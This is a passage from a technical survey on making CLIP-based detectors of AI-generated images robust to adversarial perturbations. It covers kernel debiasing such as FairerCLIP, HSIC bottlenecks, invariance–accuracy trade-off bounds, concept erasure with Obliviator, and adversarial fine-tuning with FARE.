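Results on MMD therefore apply here too. Earlier work had found that an MMD test failed to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced this failure partly to the Gaussian kernel, which they replaced with a kernel computed by a neural network. They also tuned the test for sensitivity and accounted for dependence between attacked images. With these changes, the test detected the difference.

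A Gaussian kernel can miss an attack when its width is much larger than the attack-induced shift. Suppose the width equals the typical distance between two unrelated images, and the shift is a fifth of that distance. The similarity between an image and its attacked version is then exp(−0.02), or about 0.98, and most of the variation in K comes from what the pictures show. A low HSIC with S under one Gaussian kernel is therefore weak evidence that a map has removed the attack. A defender should try several widths and also train new classifiers to predict S.

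### Attacking only the fakes

If a training set has attacked fakes but no attacked real images, S is informative about Y. Suppose the four images in the example are now two clean real images, one clean fake and one attacked fake. Y is still (−1, −1, +1, +1), but S is now (−1, −1, −1, +1). The covariance of the two labels is 2/3, so the HSIC between Y and S is 4/9. A map whose output has no dependence on S can therefore no longer output Y.

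The best it can do, with linear kernels, is to subtract from Y whatever S predicts:

| | Real, clean | Real, clean | Fake, clean | Fake, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Y after removing S | −2/3 | −2/3 | +4/3 | 0 |

Scaled to the same variance as Y, this feature has only two thirds of the original HSIC with Y. The attacked image has to match the average of the three clean images, two of which are real, so the attacked fake is closer to the real images than to the clean fake. A threshold halfway between the clean classes would be at 1/3, so the detector would classify the attacked fake as real, which is the error the removal step was meant to prevent.

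Attacking real and fake images in equal proportion, with the same methods and the same limit ε, prevents this. If S records the method, the proportions must match for each method separately. Using PGD only on fakes and another attack only on real images would make S predictive of Y even if the overall proportions matched.

Another remedy is to measure dependence on S within each class. For the fakes, the label is −1 for clean fakes, +1 for attacked fakes and 0 for all real images. In the unbalanced set, Y has zero covariance with this label, so the penalty no longer discourages the map from encoding Y. In the balanced set, the sign-flipping feature −YS has an HSIC of 4/9 with the same label, so the penalty now discourages the map from encoding that feature. But if the data contain no attacked real images, the map cannot learn how to treat them.

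*Kernel Space Conditional Distribution Alignment for Improving Group Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduces FairAlign, an extra loss term that aligns conditional distributions of a detector's embeddings in kernel space. It removes information about gender and skin tone, not about attacks.

### FairerCLIP

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) developed kernel debiasing for CLIP in *FairerCLIP*. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing its embedding with those of text prompts that name the classes. These predictions often depend on attributes they shouldn't, such as a person's sex or the background of a photograph. FairerCLIP leaves CLIP frozen and learns one map for the image embeddings and another for the text embeddings.

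Write Z_I and Z_T for the outputs of the two maps. In this setting Y is the target attribute, such as the type of bird, and S is the unwanted one, such as the background. FairerCLIP maximises

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

The weights τ_I and τ_T set how strongly the maps avoid S. The last term keeps images aligned with their prompts, which CLIP needs in order to classify. Dep is a simplified HSIC:

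$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S)=\sum_j\sum_\beta \mathrm{Cov}^2\big(Z_j,\beta(S)\big)$$

Here Z_j is one output of the map, and β runs over a set of basis functions of the label. The outputs must have roughly unit variance and be nearly uncorrelated. Without this constraint, a map could raise its score just by multiplying its outputs by a large number.

Each output is a weighted sum of an image's kernel similarities to the training images, so the map is nonlinear in the embedding but linear in its weights. That makes an exact solution possible. If the text map is fixed, with outputs Z_O, the best image map comes from the eigenvectors u with the largest eigenvalues in

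$$L_X^\top H\left(K_Y-\tau K_S+\tau_z Z_OZ_O^\top\right)HL_X\,u=\lambda\left(\tfrac1n L_X^\top HL_X+\gamma I\right)u$$

K_Y and K_S hold the similarities between labels, L_X is a factor of the embeddings' kernel matrix (K_X = L_X L_Xᵀ), and γ is a small stabilising constant. The left side rewards directions along which images with the same Y are similar and penalises those along which images with the same S are similar. FairerCLIP solves this for the image map, then fixes that map, solves the same kind of problem for the text map, and repeats both steps. With fixed labels, neither step can lower the objective, but the final pair of maps may not be the best possible.

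The full kernel matrix would be too large for big datasets. For the 162,770 training images of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it would have more than 26 billion entries. Dehdashtian and colleagues approximate it with between 1,000 and 8,000 random Fourier features, which are random waves evaluated at each embedding. The dot product of two embeddings' features is close to the Gaussian kernel's value for that pair. The computing time then depends mainly on the number of features and much less on the number of images.

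FairerCLIP can also train without labels. It starts from CLIP's predictions of Y and S, and after each round it predicts Y again from the improved embeddings. It never updates the prediction of S, because the maps remove the information needed to predict it.

### Results on bias

The main tests used Waterbirds, where the type of bird correlates with the background, and CelebA, where hair colour correlates with sex. A group is one combination of the two attributes, such as waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14 and target labels available, and training time in seconds. The Contrastive Adapter is a small network trained on the embeddings to treat groups alike.

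| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Time, Waterbirds | Time, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 97.7 | 65.4 | 94.6 | 30.4 | 157 | 2,437 |
| Contrastive Adapter | 94.5 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 1,202 | 20,602 |
| FairerCLIP | 92.2 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 32 | 222 |

FairerCLIP had the best worst-group accuracy, but its lead over the Contrastive Adapter is within the variation between runs. It also had the lowest average accuracy of the three, 5.5 points below the linear layer on Waterbirds and 6.8 on CelebA. Its clear advantage is speed, as it trained on CelebA in under four minutes, compared with nearly six hours for the Contrastive Adapter.

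In another test, the target (high cheekbones) and the unwanted attribute (sex) were related in the population, not just in the sample. A linear layer was 84.8% accurate, but the share of people with high cheekbones whom it identified differed by 14 points between the sexes. FairerCLIP reduced this gap to 0.005 points, with an accuracy of 83.8%. Without the penalty on S, the gap was 6.4 points and accuracy was also 83.8%, so the penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy in this test.

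FairerCLIP's performance also depends on the encoder. With CLIP ResNet-50, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.4%, compared with 82.5% for the Contrastive Adapter. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet-50 embeddings, which had a lower HSIC with the bird type than the ViT-L/14 embeddings (0.14 against 0.18) and a higher HSIC with the background (0.38 against 0.24). A defender could compare encoders in the same way before training any map, using authenticity and attack labels.

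The tests without labels compare FairerCLIP with a linear projection that deletes the unwanted direction from the text embeddings. With ViT-L/14, the projection reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% on Waterbirds and 76.1% on CelebA, while FairerCLIP reached 78.1% and 86.1%. With ResNet-50, the two methods were about equal. The kernel map therefore doesn't always outperform a projection, even on the task it was designed for.

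### Putting the attack label in place of S

No published study seems to have applied kernel debiasing or adversarial feature learning to attacked CLIP embeddings of real and fake images. Using FairerCLIP against attacks is therefore an untested extension of the method. Related studies each lack some part of the combination. Khan and colleagues used neither CLIP nor kernels, and Zhang and colleagues did not train MAFL on attacked images. In *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a fake-video detector against a learned adversary to remove frequency statistics that an attacker could manipulate.

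To build the defence, the defender attacks equal numbers of real and fake images and stores frozen CLIP's embeddings of both the clean and attacked versions. The defender made the attacks and so knows S exactly. This is easier than in the bias experiments, where FairerCLIP trained on CLIP's predictions of S.

The text map is optional, since a detector needs only the image. In a FairerCLIP test with labels, removing the term that aligns images with text changed worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.0%. There is one reason to keep the text, which comes from Qin, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They found that CLIP's text embeddings are closer to fake images than to real ones, even when the text is a string of random letters. Without the text map there is nothing to alternate, and the whole defence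 is one eigenvalue problem:

$$L_X^\top H\left(K_Y-\tau K_S\right)HL_X\,u=\lambda\left(\tfrac1n L_X^\top HL_X+\gamma I\right)u$$

With only two classes, real and fake, the centred matrix HK_YH has a single nonzero eigenvalue. The left side then has at most one positive eigenvalue, so only one output can improve the objective. FairerCLIP therefore uses one output for a two-class task. The "debiased embedding" is then a single score, and the detector is a threshold on that score. The retained detection signal is easy to measure as the AUROC of the score on clean images. But a detector for a new generator can't be retrained from this score alone, so the defender would have to keep the original embeddings and solve the problem again.

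A Dep of zero also does not guarantee independence, although Dehdashtian and colleagues treat it as if it does. When S has two values, Dep is zero whenever each output has the same average for attacked and clean images. The feature Y(2 + S) meets this condition even though it reveals S completely. The sign-flipping feature −YS also meets it. An attack that pushes the two classes in opposite directions can therefore go unpenalized, just as it can leave the average shift m with no component along w. In that case, only the reward for predicting Y on attacked images helps.

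Measuring the penalty within each class and recording the attack method in S each close a different part of this gap. Krakover and colleagues list as a weakness of their distance-based attack detector its assumption that all attacks cause similar shifts. Using a yes-or-no attack label relies on a similar assumption. If one method raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, the average over all attacked images doesn't change, but labeling each method reveals both shifts.

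A defender who wants pairwise invariance can also penalize the squared difference between each image's clean and attacked scores. Like the other terms, this penalty is quadratic in the map's weights, so an exact solution still exists.

The weight τ must be chosen carefully if the data are unbalanced. In the set with one attacked fake and no attacked real images, assuming the map can give each image any score, τ = 0.8 (the value FairerCLIP used for CelebA) gives the real images a score of −0.98, the clean fake 1.28 and the attacked fake 0.67. The attacked fake is still on the fake side, but once τ exceeds 3, its score is closer to that of the real images than to that of the clean fake.

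Solving for the map would probably take minutes, and almost all the computation would go into making the attacked images. As with a learned projection, the attacker's best perturbation depends on the map, so the defender would have to attack each new map, add the resulting images to the training set and solve again. This process is not guaranteed to converge.

### The HSIC bottleneck

An older use of HSIC needs no attack label. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, reduced the features' dependence on the input itself. An attack can only act through the input, so features that depend less on the input should also move less under attack. For a network with input X and layer outputs Z_1, …, Z_M, they minimise

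$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_x\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j)-\lambda_y\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_j)$$

The λ_x term discards information about the input, and the λ_y term keeps what predicts the label.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for classifiers with a single output, such as real-versus-fake detectors. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the network's functions are continuous and bounded, the average change in output that a perturbation of size r can cause is at most a constant times r times HSIC(X, Z), plus a remainder that shrinks faster than r. Because the bound applies to the average over images, the output for some images may still change a great deal. The constant also grows with the number of pixel values, and photographs do not follow the Gaussian distribution that the bound assumes.

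The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for networks trained only on clean images. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the HSIC values are for the last layer before the output.

| Training objective | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | HSIC with input | HSIC with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 95.32 | 8.57 | 3.45 | 4.76 |
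| With λ_x term only | 10.03 | 10.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With λ_y term only | 95.50 | 1.90 | 43.71 | 8.93 |
| With both terms | 95.35 | 34.85 | 6.07 | 8.30 |

Penalising dependence on the input without rewarding dependence on the label produced a constant map, with accuracy at chance for ten classes. Using both the penalty and the reward raised accuracy under attack by 26 points without reducing clean accuracy. The same method had almost no effect on MNIST, where accuracy under a 40-step attack was 8.33%, below chance.

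The HSIC values also don't fit a simple reading of the theorem, because the ordinary network had a lower HSIC with the input than the robust one (3.45 against 6.07) but was far easier to fool. The robust network differs in having both a high HSIC with the label and a moderate one with the input. Wang and colleagues call the gain from clean training modest. When they added the two terms to adversarial training with PGD, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.4% to 44.5% and clean accuracy from 84.7% to 85.7%.

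*H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a later version, learns a mask that assigns each feature to a salient part Z_s, which the classifier uses, or a non-salient part Z_n, which it ignores. Training lowers HSIC(X, Z_s) to limit unnecessary detail in the salient part, and HSIC(Y, Z_n) to limit label information in the non-salient part. Two further terms cluster the salient features by class and pull the non-salient features of all images together. The paper's bound on how much a perturbation can change the output also shrinks as the number of salient features falls, and it allows the perturbation to differ from image to image.

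Miklautz and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs of four kinds of animal, again with clean training only. Under AutoAttack on the whole image at 2/255, H-SPLID was 48.8% accurate, the 2021 method 25.2% and an ordinary network 20.9%. Clean accuracy was between 97% and 98.1% for all three. Plain weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, was more accurate under attack than the 2021 method, at 29.3%, but had lower clean accuracy. In an ablation under PGD, the HSIC terms alone gave 45.9% accuracy, the clustering terms alone 44.1%, and all of them together 58.4%. The 2/255 limit is a quarter of the one used on CIFAR-10, so these figures describe resistance to weak attacks.

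H-SPLID assumes that part of the input is irrelevant and that each class appears in varied contexts. These assumptions fit images of an animal against a background better than AI-generated images, where the whole picture is generated and the evidence may be spread across it in fine detail. The λ_x penalty applies equally to detail left by a generator and detail added by an attacker, and only the label term favours keeping the generator's traces.

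Losing those traces is a known problem in this field. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training collapses on detectors of AI-generated images, and attributes this to entangled features that no longer preserve information about the label. Qin and colleagues address the same problem in a detector on frozen CLIP. They penalise only the information about the input that remains once the label and a text are known, so compressing the features does not compete directly with predicting the label. In practice, their penalty is the squared distance between each class's average feature and a target computed from text, which amounts to MMD with a linear kernel. They designed it to handle new generators, and in training they add random noise to the embeddings, not adversarial shifts.

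The bottleneck could also act on frozen CLIP embeddings, where X is the embedding and r is the length of the attack-induced shift. Assuming a Gaussian distribution is less far-fetched for embeddings than for pixels. But the bound is informative only for small r, and a frozen encoder can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large shift.

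## What removal costs: the trade-off between invariance and retained information

Each removal method has a setting, such as a weight or the number of deleted directions, that controls how much information about the attack label S it removes. Removing more of this information usually lowers accuracy on the authenticity label Y. Part of that loss is unavoidable for any method, and part comes from the method or embedding used. Most studies that try to separate these two parts concern attributes such as gender and race, but much of their mathematics holds for any label.

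### A lower bound on the error

Suppose 50% of the clean images in a dataset are fake, but 90% of the attacked images are, because attackers mostly disguise fakes. If a map removes all information about S (whether an image was attacked), any detector that uses only the map's output must label the same share q of clean and attacked images as fake. With q = 50%, the detector can label every clean image correctly, but it mislabels at least 40% of the attacked ones. With q = 70%, it mislabels at least 20% of each group.

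Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result. If E is the error rate in a group and p is its share of fakes, then complete removal of S implies

$$E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; |p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{attacked}}|$$

In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between p and q, because every surplus or missing "fake" label is a mistake. These two differences add up to at least the distance between the two values of p. This bound holds regardless of how the map and the classifier are designed.

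The bound limits the sum of the two error rates, so overall accuracy can hide the damage. If 10% of the images are attacked, the detector with q = 50% can have an overall error of just 4%, but all of its errors are attacked fakes that it classifies as real.

Incomplete removal loosens the bound. If the detector labels different shares of the two groups as fake, the bound falls by the difference between those shares. Zhao and Gordon tested this on census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 while a second network was trained to predict the person's sex from the features. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so the bound for complete removal is 0.197.

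| Weight on the second network | Gap between the groups' predictions | Sum of error rates | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight to 5 closed most of the gap and added only 0.020 to the errors. Raising it from 5 to 50 hardly changed the gap but added another 0.065. The bound rose by only 0.004 in that last step, too little to explain the extra errors, which probably came from training with too high a weight.

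### When removal need not cost accuracy

The bound is zero when the defender attacks the same fraction of real and fake images. Removing S separately within each class avoids the conflict even when the fractions differ, because a perfect detector gives the same answer for every image in a class.

A bound of zero doesn't mean that a good map exists, because the embedding may mix attack information with real-versus-fake information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an output that reveals no information about S can hold at most H(X|S) bits about the embedding X, where H(X|S) is the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known.

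Two real and two fake images, each with a clean and an attacked embedding, give eight embeddings. If all eight are equally likely, identifying one takes 3 bits, or 2 bits if we already know whether it was attacked (S). Removing S completely therefore discards at least one bit. A map can reach this limit by giving each attacked embedding the same output as its clean version, which discards S and preserves the real-or-fake label Y.

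But a map can also reach the limit by giving each attacked fake the output of a clean real image, and each attacked real image the output of a clean fake. This map still removes S and keeps 2 bits, but each output now comes from one real and one fake image, so Y cannot be recovered from the output. Keeping as much information as possible therefore does not guarantee keeping the information that a detector needs. To preserve that information, the defender has to use the authenticity labels or the pairs of clean and attacked images.

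The sign-flipping feature failed in the same way. Zhao and Gordon's second result limits the difference between the two groups' error rates, but it allows for such failures because one of its terms is the disagreement between the two groups' best classifiers. Matching the distributions does not remove that disagreement.

### Tracing the whole curve

A lower bound leaves open how much accuracy a defender can actually keep at each level of removal. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti set out to compute this in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*. For a map with output Z, they maximise

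$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,Y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

Dep is the simplified HSIC that FairerCLIP also uses. With λ = 0, the map is chosen without regard to S, and as λ approaches 1, it is chosen almost entirely to reduce dependence on S. The best outputs solve the same eigenvalue problem as the FairerCLIP-style defence, with (1 − λ)K_Y − λK_S in place of K_Y − τK_S. The weights are related by τ = λ/(1 − λ), so FairerCLIP's τ of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.44.

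The eigenvalues also show how many outputs to keep. The objective equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the chosen outputs, so including an output with a negative eigenvalue lowers it. As λ rises, fewer outputs have positive eigenvalues. In a test with 16 target classes, a map that always kept 15 outputs never became fully independent of S, while one that dropped outputs as λ rose got much closer to independence.

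Sadeghi and colleagues traced the curve by solving the equation for 70 to 100 values of λ per dataset, training a classifier on each result, and plotting its accuracy against the remaining dependence on S. Each solution is exact, so the points don't depend on a lucky training run.

The earlier example gives a small curve. Assume equal numbers of clean and attacked images, of which 50% and 90% are fake, and an embedding from which the map can read both labels. With linear kernels on the labels, the best single output has these squared correlations:

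| λ | Squared correlation with Y | Squared correlation with S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

The first step removes nearly four fifths of the dependence on S and 6% of the dependence on Y. Later steps remove more of the dependence on Y but much less of the dependence on S.

At the end of the curve, the output is, up to scaling, −0.5 for clean real images, 0.5 for clean fakes, −0.9 for attacked real images and 0.1 for attacked fakes. A threshold at zero still classifies every image correctly, which Zhao and Gordon's bound would rule out if the map had removed all information about S. The map has only made the average output the same for clean and attacked images. The four values are all different, so the output is enough to tell whether an image was attacked.

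Sadeghi and colleagues argue that Dep captures every kind of dependence if the outputs and the functions of S are approximately jointly Gaussian, as low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data often are. That assumption is doubtful for a detector because its scores should form two separate clusters. The trade-off curve is exact for Dep, but not necessarily for independence or accuracy.

In their experiments, the kernel solution was more stable than adversarial training and covered almost the whole range of trade-offs on three of four datasets. One dataset shows how the second network used in adversarial training can miss information about S, which the extractor is supposed to remove. Part of the input is the cosine of a hidden number u, and part of S is the sine of u. Because u and −u have the same cosine but opposite sines, the best prediction of the sine from the cosine under squared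 error is always zero. The cosine still determines the size of the sine, but a second network trained with squared error does not push the extractor to remove that information.

On the fourth dataset, New York census records, the kernel solution also missed part of the range. Maximising a weighted sum can skip points where the trade-off curve bends inwards, whatever the value of λ.

### What the labels allow and what the images allow

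A detector can lose accuracy because the two labels, Y and S, conflict, or because the images don't contain enough information to meet both requirements. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) separates these causes with two curves. The label-space curve shows the best trade-off for an imaginary classifier that already knows Y and S, and the data-space curve shows the best trade-off for one that has to work from the images.

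Results above the label-space curve are impossible. Results below the data-space curve are achievable with the available data, and those between the two curves may become achievable with more data. To estimate the data-space curve, Dehdashtian and colleagues alternate between training an image network and solving the kernel equation on its features, and they repeat the process for many values of λ. To estimate the label-space curve, they also give the network the labels.

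When predictions had to be independent of S only within each class, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100%, as expected, because a perfect classifier meets that requirement. The data-space curve was about 20 points lower where the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 points lower where it was strict. All of that gap came from what the classifier could learn from the data, not from a conflict between the labels. These tests used CelebA, with high cheekbones as the target and sex and age as S, and census data, with employment as the target and age as S.

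They then placed more than 1,000 pretrained models on the same plots. More than 100 were CLIP models that classified images from text prompts, and more than 900 were image models on which they trained a logistic classifier. On CelebA, all the CLIP models were far below the data-space curve. The best image models reached it, but only where unfairness was high, with rates of correctly identifying high cheekbones that differed by more than 11 points between groups.

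The results were better on FairFace, where the target was sex and S was race, with no visible trade-off. The estimated optimum under one within-class criterion was 96.2% accuracy with a gap of 0.3 points, while adversarial training reached 93.4% with a gap of 1.3 points. A few pretrained models did better than the data-space curve, probably because they had learned from much larger datasets. The curves are estimates, since the method does not guarantee an optimum, and Dehdashtian and colleagues computed them on all the available images, holding none back for testing.

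Nobody seems to have drawn these curves for attacked images, but they would help defenders decide what to change. If a defence falls well below the data-space curve for its encoder, a better map could help. If it is on the curve and still inaccurate, the frozen embedding lacks the necessary information, and the defender needs a different encoder.

### Linear erasure and nonlinear readers

Research on concept erasure, which removes one attribute from embeddings and tries to keep the rest, distinguishes between the types of classifier that could be used to recover the attribute afterwards. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* cites a proof that linear classifiers can recover nothing about the attribute if and only if all its groups have the same average embedding. For a yes-or-no attribute, deleting a single direction from the embeddings is enough to make the averages equal.

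The four-valued score above passes this test but still reveals S. If the groups must have the same distribution, Zhao and Gordon's bound applies in full, and the two error rates in the example must add up to at least 40%. Linear erasure can appear to sacrifice little useful information because it leaves nonlinear information about S in place.

The map can still be linear. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD between the groups, using a Gaussian kernel so that zero MMD means identical distributions. The number of dimensions kept sets the trade-off, and the projection preserves distances within them. The method assumes that all the information about S lies in a subspace that the projection can delete.

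### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti developed a nonlinear map in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. A representation is nonlinearly guarded if no classifier, even a nonlinear one, can predict S from it better than by always choosing the most common group. Earlier kernel methods mapped the embeddings into a kernel's feature space and erased S linearly there. This protects against linear classifiers in that space, but a classifier that applies another nonlinear function can still recover S.

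Obliviator therefore minimises the full HSIC between its output and S. This problem has no exact solution. When a network was trained on it in one go, the accuracy of predicting gender and profession from its output fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy reached chance. Obliviator instead changes the embeddings gradually by repeating two steps.

In the first step, a small network with one hidden layer turns the current embeddings X_i into outputs Z by minimising

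$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) - \tau_y\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y) - \tau_x\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X) - \tau_i\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X_i)$$

Here X is the original embedding. The last two terms are useful even when Y is available, because HSIC adds up many patterns of dependence and the optimiser may discard weak ones. A pattern that is weak when measured against Y may be stronger when measured against X or X_i. If the target labels are unavailable, the method drops the τ_y term and uses only the other two terms.

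The next step solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of Z that vary strongly with Y, X and X_i but have zero covariance with S. The values of the strongest functions become the embeddings X_{i+1} for the next round. This makes useful information more prominent before the next network is used to remove more of S.

### The measured cost of erasure

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on text embeddings. In the dataset Bias in Bios, the target is a person's profession and S is gender. In two sets of tweets, the target is either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user, and S is race, inferred from dialect. After each round, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines to predict S and reported the highest accuracy. In one check, the neural networks were at chance while a support vector machine was about 80% accurate.

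Obliviator reduced the best reader's accuracy at predicting S to near chance on all three datasets. On frozen BERT embeddings, without target labels, the best competing method left S predictable at 8 to 12 points above chance. The competing methods included INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict S and deletes the direction the classifier uses. Obliviator also kept more task accuracy than every competing method at the same level of erasure.

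Another experiment varied the relation between race and sentiment. The table below gives sentiment accuracy in per cent. In the 80% column, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. In the 50% column, dialect and sentiment are unrelated.

| Accuracy of predicting race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
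| Reduced to 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| Reduced to 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Reduced to 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Removing nearly all the information about race lowered accuracy by less than one point when the labels were unrelated, and by more than 14 points when they were most strongly related. For equal-sized groups with that relation, Zhao and Gordon's bound would still allow 70% accuracy after complete removal, so it does not explain the whole drop. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which makes HSIC a biased estimate of the true dependence.

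The loss of accuracy also depends on the embedding model. Erasing gender reduced profession accuracy less on LLaMA and DeepSeek embeddings than on BERT embeddings. With DeepSeek, profession accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender could no longer be read from the embeddings. The loss on BERT therefore reflected how that model had mixed gender with profession, not a necessary link between the two.

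Some of the measured information loss also came from Obliviator itself. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham compared it with a simpler method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. In the simpler method, an encoder turns an embedding X into Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the label S. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(Z, S). The decoder receives S separately, so Z only has to contain the other information needed to reconstruct X.

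When gender accuracy on BERT embeddings was near chance, at about 56%, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Obliviator kept it at 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. So at least 13 points of Obliviator's loss were avoidable, and a later method may reduce the loss further. Simai and colleagues partly attribute the difference to how Obliviator preserves information. A high HSIC between Z and X favours patterns that suit the chosen kernel, which may not be the ones that hold the most information.

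### From demographic attributes to attacks

Zhao and Gordon's bound and the limit of H(X|S) bits both apply unchanged to an attack label. The measured losses from removal don't carry over, because they depend on how a particular embedding mixes a particular pair of labels.

In one respect, attacks should be easier to remove than gender. Simai and colleagues assume that an embedding is determined by S and other content U, that U is independent of S, and that different combinations of the two give different embeddings. Gender and profession are related, so they violate the independence assumption. A defender can make the content independent of S by attacking every training image.

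Their guarantee for imperfect reconstruction also requires that a small error in the embedding not correspond to a large error in U. An attack can break this condition by moving the embeddings of fakes very close to those of real images. Only a tiny difference in the embedding then distinguishes real originals from fake ones, so even an accurate reconstruction may lose Y.

The decoder could also serve as a defence, because giving it the label "clean" for an attacked image would produce an estimate of the image's embedding before the attack. Simai and colleagues prove that such conversions are exact under ideal conditions, but only if every relabelling of the content changes its distribution. The example with eight equally likely embeddings violates this condition, so a map could match attacked fakes with clean real images. A defender has the true pairs of clean and attacked images and can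 add a loss that enforces the right match. This isn't possible for gender in biographies, because nobody has the same biography written by the same person with a different gender.

A defender may also not need complete removal. In fairness and privacy research, being able to read S is often the harm itself, but a trace of the attack need not affect a detector's decisions. Stopping early can avoid a large loss of task accuracy and much of the computation. In the 80% column above, lowering race accuracy from 65% to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy by more than 6 points. On Bias in Bios, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

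The guarantee of nonlinear guardedness is the result that carries over least. It covers every reader g of the map's output f(z), but only for a fixed distribution of embeddings. Robustness has to cover every perturbation that an attacker could choose for each image. If h is the detector on top of the map, the two quantities to keep low are

$$\max_g\; P\big[g(f(z)) = S\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \text{loss}\big(h(f(z(x+\delta))),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

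An attacker can compute a new shift after the defender has fixed the map f, whereas a person's gender does not change in response to f. The new attacked embeddings then have a different distribution, so an HSIC of zero on the old ones guarantees nothing about them. Each point on a trade-off curve therefore needs to be tested against new attacks computed for that point, and the point with the least dependence on the old attack label may not be the most robust.

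## Robust training: changing the encoder so that the shift stays small

Robust training changes the encoder itself, whereas FairerCLIP and Obliviator leave it frozen and transform its output. It recomputes the attacks throughout training and adjusts the weights so that small changes to the pixels move the embedding less.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for network weights θ that give a low loss on the most damaging perturbation of each training image:

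$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum against the current weights, and an ordinary gradient step then lowers the loss on the attacked images. The repeated attacks slow training. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), training a ResNet-50 to detect generated faces took about 3.3 hours without attacks and 15 hours with them.

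TeCoA, an earlier method, turns ImageNet's class names into text prompts and fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that attacked photographs still match the right prompt. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two faults. Training protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes, so it can distort everything else in the embedding. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so fine-tuning can change the lengths arbitrarily. Both faults matter to a fake-image detector, because authenticity isn't an ImageNet class and a linear layer is sensitive to length unless the embeddings are rescaled to the same length first.

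### Fine-tuning towards the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues therefore dropped the labels. Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, z₀, and trains a new encoder, z_θ, to minimise

$$L(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|z_\theta(x+\delta)-z_0(x)\big\|^2$$

The target for every attacked image is the embedding that the original encoder gave its clean version. Since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, the loss also limits how far the embeddings of clean images drift. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

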